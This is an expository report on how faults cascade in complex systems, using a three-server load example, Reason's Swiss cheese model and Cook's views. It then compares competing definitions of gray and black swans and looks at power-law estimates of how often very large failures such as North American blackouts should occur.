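# Gray swan failures: rare, high-impact events in complex technical systems and how they cascade

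## How a fault becomes a cascade

Power grids, payment networks, hospitals and data centers contain thousands of parts, and on any given day some are broken. Users rarely notice, because engineers build these systems to keep working despite broken parts. Occasionally, though, a small breakdown sets off others until the whole system stops. Engineers call this a cascading failure, or cascade, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. Research on cascades comes from fields that developed largely separately, including computer engineering, the sociology of organizations and the psychology of human error.

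Writers on risk call a rare, damaging event a gray swan if people could have foreseen that kind of event, and a black swan if the people concerned had never conceived of it. The distinction helps establish what people could have prepared for, which matters when assigning blame after a disaster and deciding what to spend before the next one.

### Faults, errors and failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines its terms broadly enough to cover a logic gate or a network with its human operators. A system is a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a smaller system, down to the level at which the analyst no longer cares what is inside. Components deliver services to one another, such as water from a pump or records from a database. A failure is the event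 in which a service stops being correct. A fault is the cause, or what investigators judge to be the cause, of an error, which is a wrong state inside a component. An error may lead to a failure, or it may never affect anything outside the component.

Suppose a shop's accounting program divides each day's takings by the number of customers, and the programmer forgot to allow for a day with none. The omission is a fault. It does nothing for years because somebody always comes in, and during that time it is called a dormant fault or, more commonly, a latent defect. Then a snowstorm keeps everyone at home, and the program divides by zero and stores a meaningless number in memory, which is the error. The program fails when it prints that number in the daily summary. According to Avizienis and colleagues, most of the faults that remain in large software are hard to find for a similar reason, because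 they become active only under rare, complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests.

The failure of one component is a fault for the next. If the shop's ordering system reads the meaningless number and orders no stock, the chain of fault, error and failure begins again. Many errors never lead to a failure, because a later calculation overwrites the wrong value or nobody uses it. Designers may also have added redundancy, meaning spare parts or duplicated work, to keep an error in one place from becoming a failure of the whole system.

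How quickly a fault spreads also depends on coupling, which is how direct and fast the links between parts are. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, describes a tightly coupled system as one where processing cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, only one method reaches the goal, and the only spares are those designed in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, such as a university that has to replace a dean, people can delay, reorder and improvise. A dam is far simpler than a university but tightly coupled. Engineers can usually understand what has gone wrong in a dam, but they cannot isolate the failed part, so it brings down others.

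### Three servers

In a simple example, three servers (computers that answer requests over a network) share incoming work equally. Each can handle 100 units and crashes above that. When one fails, a load balancer, the device that distributes the requests, sends the failed server's share to the remaining servers.

If three servers each carry 60 units, the total is 180. When one fails, the other two carry 90 each and service continues. If each server starts with 70 units, the total is 210, and one failure leaves the other two with 105 each, which is more than either can handle. When one of them crashes, the last server receives all 210 units and crashes too.

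A group of *n* equal servers can absorb the loss of one only if each carries no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, which for three servers is two thirds, or about 66.7 units. If traffic grows by a sixth, from 60 units per server to 70, the system crosses this limit without any visible sign, because customers still get every answer and each server still has 30 units free. The three servers have 90 units of spare capacity in total, but 30 of those are lost with the server that fails, and the remaining 60 cannot take in the 70 units it was carrying.

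A good service record can't distinguish the two systems either, because as long as no server fails, a year of perfect service is as certain at 70 units as at 60. A record that included a server failure would be more useful, but it would show only how the system handled that day's load. To learn the margin, someone has to calculate it or deliberately take a server offline.

The quieter system has the same problem once it has survived the loss of one server. The two remaining servers then carry 90 units each and customers see no change, but another loss would put all 180 units on the last server. Engineers call the routine use of redundancy to compensate for errors masking. Avizienis and colleagues warn that masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of the redundancy itself, so practical designs usually detect errors as well as compensating for them.

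Outside computing, the margin is harder to calculate, and inspectors can miss it. Perrow recounts that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration declared a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a gas release there sent about 100 people to hospital. The inspectors then returned and decided that the plant had been an accident waiting to happen. Perrow tells the story as a warning about hindsight, and the accident seems to have influenced the second verdict. This is only one anecdote, but at least one of the two inspections must have misjudged how close the plant was to an accident.

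### What started it, why it spread, why it lasted

Accounts of disasters tend to confuse what started a failure with why it spread. In the crash at 70 units, the trigger was the failure of one server, say from a burnt-out power supply. The crash spread because the surviving servers had too little spare capacity and the load balancer passed them all of the failed server's work at once. At 60 units, the same fault could have gone unnoticed outside the building.

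An overloaded system usually handles less work than it did before the overload. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large online services, gives the example of a cluster of servers that handles 1,000 requests a second until a neighboring cluster fails and pushes the first cluster's traffic to 1,200. The servers run short of resources and crash or miss deadlines, so the cluster answers well under 1,000 requests a second. The load balancer may then send the traffic to another cluster and overload that one too. The whole sequence can take a couple of minutes.

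An outage can continue after its trigger has been fixed. Suppose that technicians replace the power supply ten minutes after the crash. The repaired server starts up alone, receives 210 units of traffic, and crashes again. If the technicians bring the servers back one at a time, they must first hold traffic down to 100 units, less than half of what the system carried without difficulty that morning. In a larger example from Google, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began to crash at 11,000 will almost certainly keep crashing at 9,000, because only a fraction of its servers are up at any moment. If that fraction is a tenth, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover.

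Separating these questions is useful because they call for different repairs. A new power supply addresses the trigger. More spare capacity, or a load balancer that refuses work instead of passing it on, limits the spread. A plan for restarting under reduced traffic addresses the persistence. If an investigation stops at the power supply, the system stays at 70 units per server, and another trigger could start the same cascade.

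The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, complained that people looking for a culprit often stop investigating once they have found someone's mistake. His example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, whose operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Reason calls these acts the immediate trigger of the explosion. But the test plan for that night itself required the emergency cooling system to be off, as Reason (1990) had pointed out in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*. Some of the habit of stopping early may come from the theories investigators use. The domino model of the 1930s, which *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes alongside Reason's, represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes, four of which direct attention mainly to the person.

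A late step in a cascade is also easy to mistake for the first. In another of Google's illustrations, poor settings for garbage collection, the routine that frees memory a program no longer needs, slow down one group of servers. Unfinished requests pile up and take memory that the servers had been using to store common answers. More requests therefore pass through to a second group of servers, which crashes. If another team runs the second group, it will find no cause for the crash in its own machines.

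In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook goes further and calls the search for a root cause "fundamentally wrong", arguing that a catastrophe always needs several failures together. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a failure. At 70 units per server, a single component breaks and everything else follows, so there is a second failure only if the thin margin counts as one. Cook would presumably count it, since he holds that complex systems always run with flaws that are harmless singly. That makes his claim hard to refute, but also nearly true by definition. Asking separately about trigger, spread and persistence addresses most of Cook's concern and still lets an investigator identify which part broke first.

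### Three ways to lose every server

Three failed servers look much the same whatever the cause, but their failures may be related in different ways. The failures may be independent. If two power supplies burn out in the same week for unconnected reasons, even the system at 60 units goes down. Simple redundancy works well against such coincidences, which become rarer with each server the owner adds.

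The failures may instead cause one another, as they do at 70 units, where the first server's failure overloads the rest. An extra server then helps only if the remaining servers have enough spare capacity after one fails.

Components can also fail together because they share a cause, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose all three servers run the same program, and a defect in it stops them at midnight on a certain date. They would stop whatever their load, and a fourth server running the same program would stop with them. Avizienis and colleagues observe that identical duplicates are a reasonable protection when hardware breaks at random, because the machines then fail independently. Protecting against a design defect that reliably reappears under the same conditions requires separate designs that do the same job.

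These relations can combine. For example, a shared defect might stop two servers, and the third might then fail from overload. The distinction matters most when somebody estimates the chance of losing everything by multiplying the chances of losing each part, because that calculation is valid only if the failures are independent.

### Layers of defense

Reason's picture of how accidents happen is probably the best known in safety research. A hazardous system has many layers of defense. Some are engineered, such as alarms, physical barriers and automatic shutdowns, while others consist of people, such as pilots and control-room staff, or of procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, so Reason compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, because the next slice stops whatever comes through. An accident happens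 only when holes in many layers briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the picture developed in several steps over ten years, under the direct influence of Reason's colleague John Wreathall.

Holes have two sources in this model. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is immediate and usually brief. Latent conditions come from designers, managers and procedure writers, and can lie dormant for years. The capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 involved both. According to Reason, an overworked and undermanned crew left harbor with the bow doors open, under strong pressure from management to keep a tight schedule. An unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock had also left the ship lying nose-down. Reason holds that in disasters like this one each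 cause was necessary and none was sufficient, but nobody can check this by rerunning the voyage with one cause removed.

Reason cited an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 significant events at power plants in 1983 and 1984. The institute identified 387 root causes, at least 92 percent of which were human in origin. By Reason's count, operators initiated only about 8 percent of the total, and most of the rest came from maintenance or management decisions. The 8 percent seems to be the share the institute attributed to failure to follow procedures. If Reason had also attributed the causes listed under lack of knowledge or training to operators, their share would have roughly doubled, so the figure supports his argument less firmly than its precision suggests.

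The model needs amending for cascades, because in a cascade one hole opens the next. When the first server fails, the other two become inadequate. A single latent condition can also weaken several layers at once. For example, a short-staffed night shift means slower operators, postponed maintenance and fewer people to question an odd reading. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* presents the holes as opening and closing at random, but in both cases they line up more often than they would by chance.

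Reason thought that elaborate layers of defense also hide the state of a system from the people who run it. Cook added that reviews after an accident nearly always find earlier near-accidents, which the defenses had stopped. The two disagreed about what anyone could have done with such signs. Reason believed that most triggers were impossible to foresee, but that inspectors with enough access and knowledge could find latent conditions beforehand. Cook thought that the flaws in a working system change constantly, and that it is difficult to see in advance how any of them might contribute to a disaster.

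The example of the three servers favors Reason's idea, since a single division exposes the defect. Dangerous flaws are harder to identify in a hospital or a reactor, where inspectors can find any number of flaws and most will never hurt anyone. Reason conceded in 1990 that his idea would fail if investigators could recognize latent failures only after the event, and that researchers still had to find general indicators of a system's health and show that these were connected with accidents.

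## What makes an event a gray swan and not a black one

Reason and Cook disagreed about whether anyone could identify the conditions for a disaster beforehand. People who classify disasters as black or gray swans ask a similar question afterward: whether the victims or managers could have expected something like it. Definitions vary, so an event that is gray under one may be black or white under another.

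The metaphor dates from when Europeans had seen only white swans and used "black swan" to mean something impossible. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, recount that the Dutch skipper Antony Caen reported black swans in Australia in 1636, but people at home doubted him until Willem de Vlamingh brought back specimens more than 60 years later. Until then, some Europeans had heard of black swans and dismissed the reports, which is different from never having imagined such a bird. Much of the disagreement over definitions concerns that difference.

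### Rival definitions

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who popularized the metaphor, describes black swans in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) as events with large consequences that fall outside what people can expect and model. Gray swans are also rare and have large consequences, but they fit the statistical pattern of earlier events. His example is the British pound's sudden move after the unexpected result of the Brexit referendum. Someone who assumed that currency movements follow a bell curve would have thought such a jump practically impossible. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, where very large movements are far more frequent, the jump was unusual but consistent with the pound's past.

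Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, sort events by the size of their consequences and by what people knew beforehand:

| Consequences | Known event, probability can be estimated | Known event, probability unknown | Event not conceived of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme or high | White swan | Gray swan | Black swan |
| Moderate or low | Duck | Duck | Duck |

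The distinction between white and gray swans comes from the economist Frank Knight, who separated risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. Barth and Schreft add black swans, which are events that nobody has identified as possible. After a gray swan, people keep their theories and adjust the numbers in them, but after a black swan they need new theories. Barth and Schreft don't define black swans by rarity, because calling an event rare means claiming to know roughly how often it happens.

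Barth and Schreft's gray swan overlaps with Taleb's less than the shared name suggests. If a statistician has fitted the right distribution to the pound's movements, the probability of a large jump is at least roughly known. Taleb would still call the jump gray, but Barth and Schreft would have to call it white if it did enough damage to count as a swan. An event to which nobody can attach a probability is gray for Barth and Schreft but not for Taleb, because it has no statistical pattern to fit.

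De Marzo, Gabrielli and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the Unexpected*, turned the colors into arithmetic. From the sizes of past events they estimate an upper cutoff, the largest event the system can produce. They then score a new event by its "blackness":

blackness = (new event − old record) / (estimated cutoff − old record)

An event below the old record has a negative score and is white. An event with a score between 0 and 1 is gray, and one with a score above 1 is black. Suppose a company's longest outage so far lasted 10 hours, and the cutoff estimated from its history is 14 hours. A 12-hour outage then scores 0.5 and is gray, while an 18-hour outage scores 2 and is black.

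The blackest event De Marzo and colleagues examined was the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 981 in March 1974. It killed 346 people, about twice as many as the worst earlier air accident, and past accidents had suggested an upper limit of around 200 deaths. But wide-body aircraft, introduced a few years before, carried about twice as many passengers as older models. Anyone who knew their capacity could have foreseen a crash on that scale. De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that evidence from outside the data sometimes reveals such a change in advance. Their score therefore measures how far an event's size departs from those of past events, which is only indirectly related to whether people could have expected it.

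De Marzo and colleagues also treat ignorance in the opposite way from Barth and Schreft. When there are too few past events to estimate a cutoff, De Marzo and colleagues count no new event as black, however large it is. Barth and Schreft place an event closer to black the less people know about that kind of event.

The climate scientists Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel (2016) used "gray swan" for storms that are absent from the historical record but foreseeable from physics. For example, they simulated storms in the Persian Gulf, where nobody had recorded a tropical cyclone, and estimated how likely one was to flood Dubai. Such a storm is hard to place in Barth and Schreft's grid because it lies outside human experience yet has an estimated probability.

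The political scientist Michael Mazarr adds the condition that a gray swan is a risk people discussed beforehand and then discounted.

### Three tests

These definitions conflict because they combine three questions that can have different answers. The questions can serve as separate tests: conceivability (had anyone conceived of this kind of event?), frequency (could anyone have estimated how often it happens?) and action (did the people responsible act on what they knew?).

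Santoli and Siebenbrunner rely on conceivability alone. They call an event black for an observer who cannot imagine it, which they treat as a deeper ignorance than not knowing its probability. Someone who can list the possible events but doesn't know their probabilities can still prepare for the worst one on the list, but cannot prepare in this way for an event that is missing from it.

Santoli and Siebenbrunner also offer a proof that such events must occur. They assume that some event that happens is so bad that nobody can imagine a worse one, and that for every event that happens, a worse one also happens. It follows that something unimaginable happens, but the second assumption is doubtful for engineered systems. A company with three servers can lose at most three, although the harm to its customers may have no such clear limit.

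The frequency test requires evidence that could support an estimate, because people can easily produce a number without it. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold contracts that would pay out if mortgage securities failed. According to Barth and Schreft, sellers priced such contracts on the belief that house prices could not fall in many US states at once. The probability the sellers had in mind was badly wrong.

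Estimates of how often an event occurs also go out of date. Bank runs had become white swans in Barth and Schreft's terms, because deposit insurance had made them rare and economists understood them well. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed that online banking and uninsured deposits had changed the risk of a run. Events usually move from black toward white as people learn about them, but a change in the system can reverse this.

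The action test is about what people do with their knowledge. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that people can encounter a black swan even in an unchanged world, because they treat a small probability as zero and misjudge how bad the outcome would be. Their mathematical model uses the same list of possible situations for the person and the real world. If the person has never thought of a situation, the model adds it to the list with a probability of zero.

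Grouping events people think impossible with events they have never imagined is reasonable for predicting decisions, since a manager who thinks a flood is impossible and one who has never heard of floods will both leave the generator in the basement. It is less helpful to an investigator, because the first manager needed a better argument and the second needed information. Under Santoli and Siebenbrunner's definition, the flood is a black swan only for the second manager.

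People do not always neglect small risks. In an example from Lee and colleagues, most people would pay a premium of 15 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000, although the average loss is only 10. Rarity alone therefore does not explain why nobody prepared for an event, and sometimes the reason is that protection would have cost more than it was worth.

### Neighboring terms

The tests help distinguish gray swans from several similar ideas. A white swan is both conceivable and frequent, so insurers can price it and engineers can design for it.

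The policy analyst Michele Wucker's "gray rhino" is a highly probable, damaging threat that people can see coming but neglect. In this it is much like Mazarr's gray swan, except that it is not rare. The three servers from earlier, each carrying 70 units, are closer to a rhino than a swan, because power supplies burn out regularly and anyone can predict what happens next by dividing the total load between the two remaining servers.

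The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell calls a rare combination of familiar events a "perfect storm". Analysts can estimate how often the combination occurs if they know how often each event occurs and how the events depend on one another. The coincidence of two burnt-out power supplies described earlier is a small example. When nobody knows how strongly the events depend on one another, the estimate fails and a perfect storm becomes hard to distinguish from a gray swan.

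The physicist Didier Sornette uses "dragon king" for an extremely large event that arises differently from the smaller events in the same system, often through feedback. For example, if crews put out every small fire in a forest, dead wood accumulates until one fire grows too large to control. Sornette thinks such events may give warning signs. The term describes how an event arises, regardless of what people knew beforehand, so the same fire could be both a dragon king and a gray swan.

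### COVID-19

Writers disagree on whether COVID-19 was a black, gray or white swan. Barth and Schreft cite three publications that call the pandemic a black swan and two that call it a gray one, meaning unprecedented and highly unlikely but conceivable. They also cite an interview in which Taleb called it a white swan, meaning a high-impact event that was certain to happen.

Much of the disagreement over whether an event is a white or a gray swan comes from people considering different periods of time. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 1 percent chance of starting each year. The chance of at least one is then about 63 percent over a century and 95 percent over three centuries, which is close to certain. A minister who serves for four years faces a chance of about 4 percent and may honestly call a pandemic highly unlikely. Calling it unprecedented is harder to defend, because pandemics have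 happened before.

Barth and Schreft call COVID-19 a black swan. Because nobody can classify an unimagined event in advance, they look for five signs in its aftermath: government intervention, news coverage, coordination between jurisdictions, adaptation by businesses, and new laws. They find most of these in abundance. They concede that experts had long warned of a pandemic, but argue that COVID-19 changed people's understanding of how fast a disease could spread and how much supply chains depended on one another.

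However, all five signs measure people's reactions, and people react to damage as well as to surprise. A long-predicted earthquake that destroyed a capital city would also bring emergency laws and months of news coverage. Barth and Schreft's grid separates consequences from prior awareness, but the five signs can't reliably distinguish a black swan from an extreme gray one.

Their account of how gray swans arise also weakens their case for calling COVID-19 a black swan. They write that once a black swan has happened, people know that events of its kind are possible, and they trace pandemics back at least to the sixth century. They even classify the 2003 SARS outbreak, caused by a related virus, as a gray swan. Their best reason for treating COVID-19 differently is that the world had changed since SARS. International tourist arrivals, for instance, rose from 698 million in 2002 to almost 1,465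 million in 2019. But people could see travel growing and could have inferred that a new virus would spread faster.

De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a pandemic would have to kill more than 5 billion people to count as a black swan. The cutoff is so high because few pandemics are on record, which leaves little data to constrain it. COVID-19 would be a white swan by their rule, since it killed far fewer people than the Black Death, to which they attribute 200 million deaths. But they classify one of its side effects, the 75 percent monthly swing in an oil-price index in spring 2020, as a gray swan.

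COVID-19 easily passes the test of conceivability, but it passes the frequency test only loosely because so few pandemics are on record. That makes it a gray swan, though close to a white one. Some of its economic effects may have been closer to black swans than the pandemic itself was.

### September 11

Barth and Schreft call the attacks of September 11, 2001, a black swan and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center a gray one. De Marzo and colleagues also classify the 2001 attacks as a black swan, based on the number of deaths, but they could not find a clear reason why the cutoff jumped. Taleb says the attacks were a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists.

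A terrorist attack on the World Trade Center was plainly conceivable in 2001, because one had already happened. Hijackings were familiar too. It is less clear whether anyone responsible could have expected hijackers to fly airliners into buildings, but there had been a hint in December 1994, when hijackers seized an Air France airliner in Algiers and French authorities suspected that they meant to crash it in Paris.

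The attacks therefore seem to have been gray for the aviation security authorities. This kind of event was conceivable, but nobody could have given a sensible estimate of its frequency. One could reply that the attacks were black even for these authorities, because the suspicion of 1994 had not reached the right people or because a coordinated attack with several aircraft was a different kind of event. These replies lead to two general objections to the scheme.

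### Who was surprised?

One objection to the distinction is that it depends on the observer. A turkey that has been fed well every day has no reason to expect slaughter, but the butcher knows the date in advance. Taleb calls the slaughter a black swan for the turkey and a white one for the butcher, and he regards this dependence on the observer as a central property of black swans. If the color depends on what people knew, managers may be able to excuse themselves by pleading ignorance. De Marzo and colleagues complain that policymakers can misuse the term because it lacks a quantitative definition. They note that many governments called COVID-19 a black swan, although several studies and Taleb himself had pointed out that a new virus might spread.

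Barth and Schreft judge events against common wisdom so that the classification doesn't depend on one person's beliefs. It still depends on which group is consulted, because virologists and bankers did not share a common view of pandemics in 2019.

It seems better to accept that whether an event is a gray or a black swan depends on the observer, and to say who the observer is. Courts use evidence to decide whether something was a secret, even though that also depends on who knew it. After an outage, the relevant observers are usually the people who run, regulate or rely on the system. Their knowledge should include whatever they could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, an operator could make a gray swan count as a black one by not reading reports.

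Taleb points out that an event can be gray to someone who uses a heavy-tailed distribution and black to a statistician who uses a thin-tailed one, under which extreme events almost never occur. The statistician's surprise is a poor excuse if the better method was available at the time.

### How much detail?

The other objection is that a writer could apparently make the same event a gray swan or a black one by changing how much detail the description includes. Every event is unprecedented if described in enough detail, and "something will go wrong" is vague enough to cover them all. For example, "a day-long global cloud outage" was foreseeable because many companies rent computing from the same few cloud providers, but the exact chain of causes behind any particular outage was not.

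Santoli and Siebenbrunner address vague expectations. A person may expect some unimaginable event to happen, and may even prepare to benefit from it, without having imagined the specific event.

In their model, people can imagine an event if they can work out a response to it. This definition also suggests that an event should be described in only as much detail as the people concerned need to know what to do.

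A hospital that keeps its records in the cloud can prepare for a day without them by printing medication lists every night. The staff do not need to know whether a faulty update or a fire will cause the outage, but they need a more specific warning than "something will go wrong" to have a reason to print the lists. The cloud provider's engineers need more detail because they have to prevent the outage or repair it. If the outage came from an interaction between two programs that nobody had thought of, it could be a gray swan for the hospital and a black swan for the engineers.

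The rule also applies to September 11. The description "a terrorist attack on the World Trade Center" might have led to better vehicle barriers, but only a description that included hijackers willing to crash the aircraft would have suggested stronger cockpit doors.

The rule is imperfect. A cash reserve helps against almost any misfortune, so even the vaguest fear is a reason to hold one, and Barth and Schreft's policy proposals rely on general protection of this kind. The rule works best with measures that people would have no reason to take unless they expected a particular kind of event.

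### Hindsight and written warnings

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff (1975), participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told a supposed outcome judged it more likely than those who weren't told one.

Taleb's definition of a black swan includes such after-the-fact explanation, but Santoli and Siebenbrunner leave it out as inessential. Under either definition, investigators may mistake a black swan for a gray one. In Perrow's anecdote about the chemical plant, the inspectors did not conclude that the plant was prone to accidents until after one had happened.

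A warning written before the event is the obvious way to avoid hindsight bias, because knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced it. The warning largely settles whether people could have conceived of this kind of event, since at least one person had, but it doesn't show that the event was likely or that anyone should have acted.

Suppose experts publish 1,000 warnings, each about a different event with a 1 percent chance of happening in the next ten years. About ten of the events happen. After each one, investigators find the warning, and its author looks farsighted. The other 990 warnings were just as reasonable, but nobody goes back to read them. Acting on every warning would have meant paying for 1,000 precautions to prevent about ten disasters, which may or may not have been worthwhile.

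Investigators can partly correct for this by collecting the other warnings that the same people received at the time. Ignoring one warning is hard to excuse if an operator had five comparable ones, but easier to understand if there were five thousand. Investigators also need to check whether the warning was detailed enough to suggest a response and whether it reached anyone who could respond. An article in a specialist journal shows what was known in the field, but the operator may never have seen it.

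The absence of a known warning is weaker evidence about whether an event was foreseeable than the presence of one, because engineers may have thought the danger too obvious to write down, or a company may have kept its warnings private.

### A working definition

In this report, a gray swan is a rare, high-impact event whose type could be foreseen from existing knowledge, though its date, path or probability could not. A black swan is a high-impact event of a type that the people concerned had not imagined beforehand.

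These definitions don't cover cases where the knowledge exists but hasn't reached the people concerned. The event is gray if they could have found that knowledge with reasonable effort. Otherwise, it may be gray for specialists but black for them, so anyone describing the event should specify whose perspective they are using.

Gray swans in this sense include both Lin and Emanuel's storms, which have an estimated probability, and Barth and Schreft's events, which have none. The term "white swan" then best fits events whose frequency people can estimate reliably enough to budget for, so white and gray swans differ in degree.

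The definition doesn't depend on whether people acted on what they knew, though Mazarr's usage does. If it did, a flood that overwhelmed a city's defenses would be a gray swan only if the city had discounted the risk, and an identical flood in a well-prepared city would need another name. Whether people acted matters more for deciding who was responsible.

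## How often very large failures should be expected

The probability of a gray swan is usually uncertain, but the people who pay for protection still need to estimate how often one will happen. They can extrapolate from the sizes of past failures to larger ones. If the failure they fear has never happened, they can base the estimate on how long the system has run without it. Either estimate can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

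### Bell curves and power laws

Many quantities cluster around a typical value. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, give the example of height. American men are about 180 centimeters tall, and even the most extreme heights differ from that by only about a factor of two. Town sizes vary far more. The average US city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but the largest had about a thousand times as many, so the average gives little idea of the size of the places people live in.

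Heights roughly follow a bell curve, in which values become rare very quickly as they get further from the average. Suppose the repair times at a factory also follow a bell curve, with an average of 100 minutes and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 minutes. About 1 repair in 740 takes longer than 160 minutes, and about 1 in 3.5 million takes longer than 200. Repairs exceed 200 minutes about 4,700 times less often than they exceed 160, although 200 is only a quarter higher.

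Under a power law, rarity depends only on the ratio between two sizes. Above some minimum size, the chance that an event is at least as large as *x* is

P(size ≥ *x*) = (*x* / minimum)^(−*a*)

where *a* is the tail exponent. If *a* is 1.5, events ten times larger are 10^1.5 times rarer, or about 32 times. Of 1,000 outages that last at least an hour, about 32 last at least 10 hours and one lasts at least 100. Raising the limit by a quarter, as in the factory, makes events only 1.4 times rarer.

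A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If the exponent is 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite. If it is 1 or less, the average is infinite too, and the average of the events so far never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new event outweighs most of the earlier ones. Researchers often quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is larger by one, so a published figure of 2.5 may mean a tail exponent of 1.5.

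### Why the largest past event is a poor guide

Designers often prepare for the worst event on record and add a safety margin. Suppose a system has run for 20 years and will run for another 20 under the same conditions. The largest event of the 40 years is equally likely to fall in either half, so the next 20 years have a 50 percent chance of breaking the record. This is true whether event sizes follow a bell curve or a power law, but under a power law the new record is likely to exceed the old one by much more.

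In the factory, a repair that breaks a record of 160 minutes has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of taking more than 200. With a tail exponent of 1.5, an event that breaks the record has a 35 percent chance of being at least twice as large as the old one, and a 3 percent chance of being at least ten times as large. If each 20-year period contains many events, the next period has about a 26 percent chance of including one at least twice as large as the old record. A wall built to withstand double the worst past event would have the same chance of failing in that period.

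North American blackouts provide a real example. According to Weron and Simonsen, in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, the August 1996 blackout in the Northwest disconnected 30,390 megawatts and 7.5 million customers. A 2003 blackout in the Northeast disconnected 61,800 megawatts, about twice as much, and left 50 million people without power. *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics* (2018) cites a blackout in India that affected about 620 million. India's grid is a different system, so its blackout did not break the American record, but a worldwide limit based on that record would have been too low by a factor of more than ten.

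These calculations assume that conditions stay the same. If they change, as they did when wide-body aircraft doubled the number of people who could die in one crash, the record is an even poorer guide.

### What blackout records show

Power grids are a useful test because North American utilities must report major disturbances. Carreras, Newman and colleagues found power-law tails in several measures of blackout size over 15 years (*Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, 2004). Weron and Simonsen extended the series to 2002, for a total of 646 blackouts, and estimated a tail exponent of 1 for power lost. Hines, Apt and Talukdar also reported strong support for a power law, using data up to 2006, and found that large blackouts in the United States had not become less frequent (*Large blackouts in North America*, 2009).

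The exponent matters for deciding which blackouts to worry about. Risk analysts commonly multiply an event's frequency by its cost. With a tail exponent of 1, blackouts ten times larger are ten times rarer. If cost rises in proportion to size, all the blackouts between 100 and 1,000 megawatts together cost as much over time as all those between 1,000 and 10,000. With an exponent of 1.5, the blackouts in the higher range would together cost about a third as much as those in the lower range.

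Weron and Simonsen conclude that large blackouts carry much more total risk than small ones. With an exponent of exactly 1, this follows only if cost grows faster than size, which it may well do, since larger blackouts probably take longer to repair. *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007) claims more cautiously that probability falls about as fast as cost rises, which is enough to make large blackouts worth worrying about. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found that large blackouts in the western grid carried more risk than medium-sized ones.

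Clauset and colleagues are more skeptical about power laws in general. Samples from many distributions can look roughly straight in a histogram on logarithmic scales, which researchers used to treat as evidence of a power law. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law to the tail, generate artificial data from it, and check how often the artificial data fit as badly as the real data. They then compare the power law with other distributions. Of 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, 17 passed the first test. After the comparison, the power law was truly convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

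The blackout data passed the first test, but the evidence was thin. Of the 211 US blackouts in the data, which covered 1984 to 2002, only 59 belonged to the tail, each affecting at least 230,000 customers. The estimated tail exponent was 1.3, give or take 0.3. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, fit about equally well. The test could not firmly reject even an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail. Hines and colleagues had four more years of data, but strong support for a power law does not rule out a log-normal, because the two curves are nearly identical over the range most records cover.

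The difference becomes important for events larger than any on record. These figures can be used to estimate how often a blackout would affect 75 million customers, ten times the record in the data. A tail exponent of 1.3 gives about once in 600 years. Exponents of 1.0 and 1.6, both within the margin of error, give about once in 100 years and once in 3,400 years. A log-normal distribution that fit the same blackouts could give a much longer interval. Any of these estimates may also be too pessimistic, because a grid cannot disconnect more customers than it has, and the power law must stop holding somewhere below that limit.

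The planner can still be fairly confident that a bell curve based on the average blackout would be badly wrong. Blackouts in the data affected about 254,000 customers on average, with a standard deviation of about 610,000. The largest was almost 12 standard deviations above the average, which would essentially never happen if blackout sizes followed a bell curve.

### Sandpiles and fire roads

One of two well-known explanations for the heavy tail in blackout sizes compares the grid to a sandpile. As grains of sand drop onto a table one at a time, the pile grows steeper until a single grain can start a slide of almost any size. The slides then keep the slope near that steepness. Physicists call this self-organized criticality, because the pile reaches the critical slope without anyone adjusting it.

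*Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) summarizes an argument by Carreras and colleagues that growing demand pushes a grid toward its limits while utilities keep upgrading the weakest lines. These opposing pressures hold the grid near the point where a small disturbance can spread widely. If they are right, preventing small blackouts may not make large ones rarer, because owners have less reason to upgrade a grid that seems reliable, even as demand keeps growing.

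Carreras and colleagues applied the same statistical analysis to blackouts and a simulated sandpile and got results of the same form. Weron and Simonsen used the same blackout database and disagreed. The waiting times between slides in a sandpile should follow an exponential distribution, as they would if slides started at random at a constant rate. Weron and Simonsen found that the waiting times between blackouts had a heavier tail than an exponential distribution. They also found that about 30 percent of blackouts happened in July and August, while Carreras and colleagues had found no such seasonal pattern.

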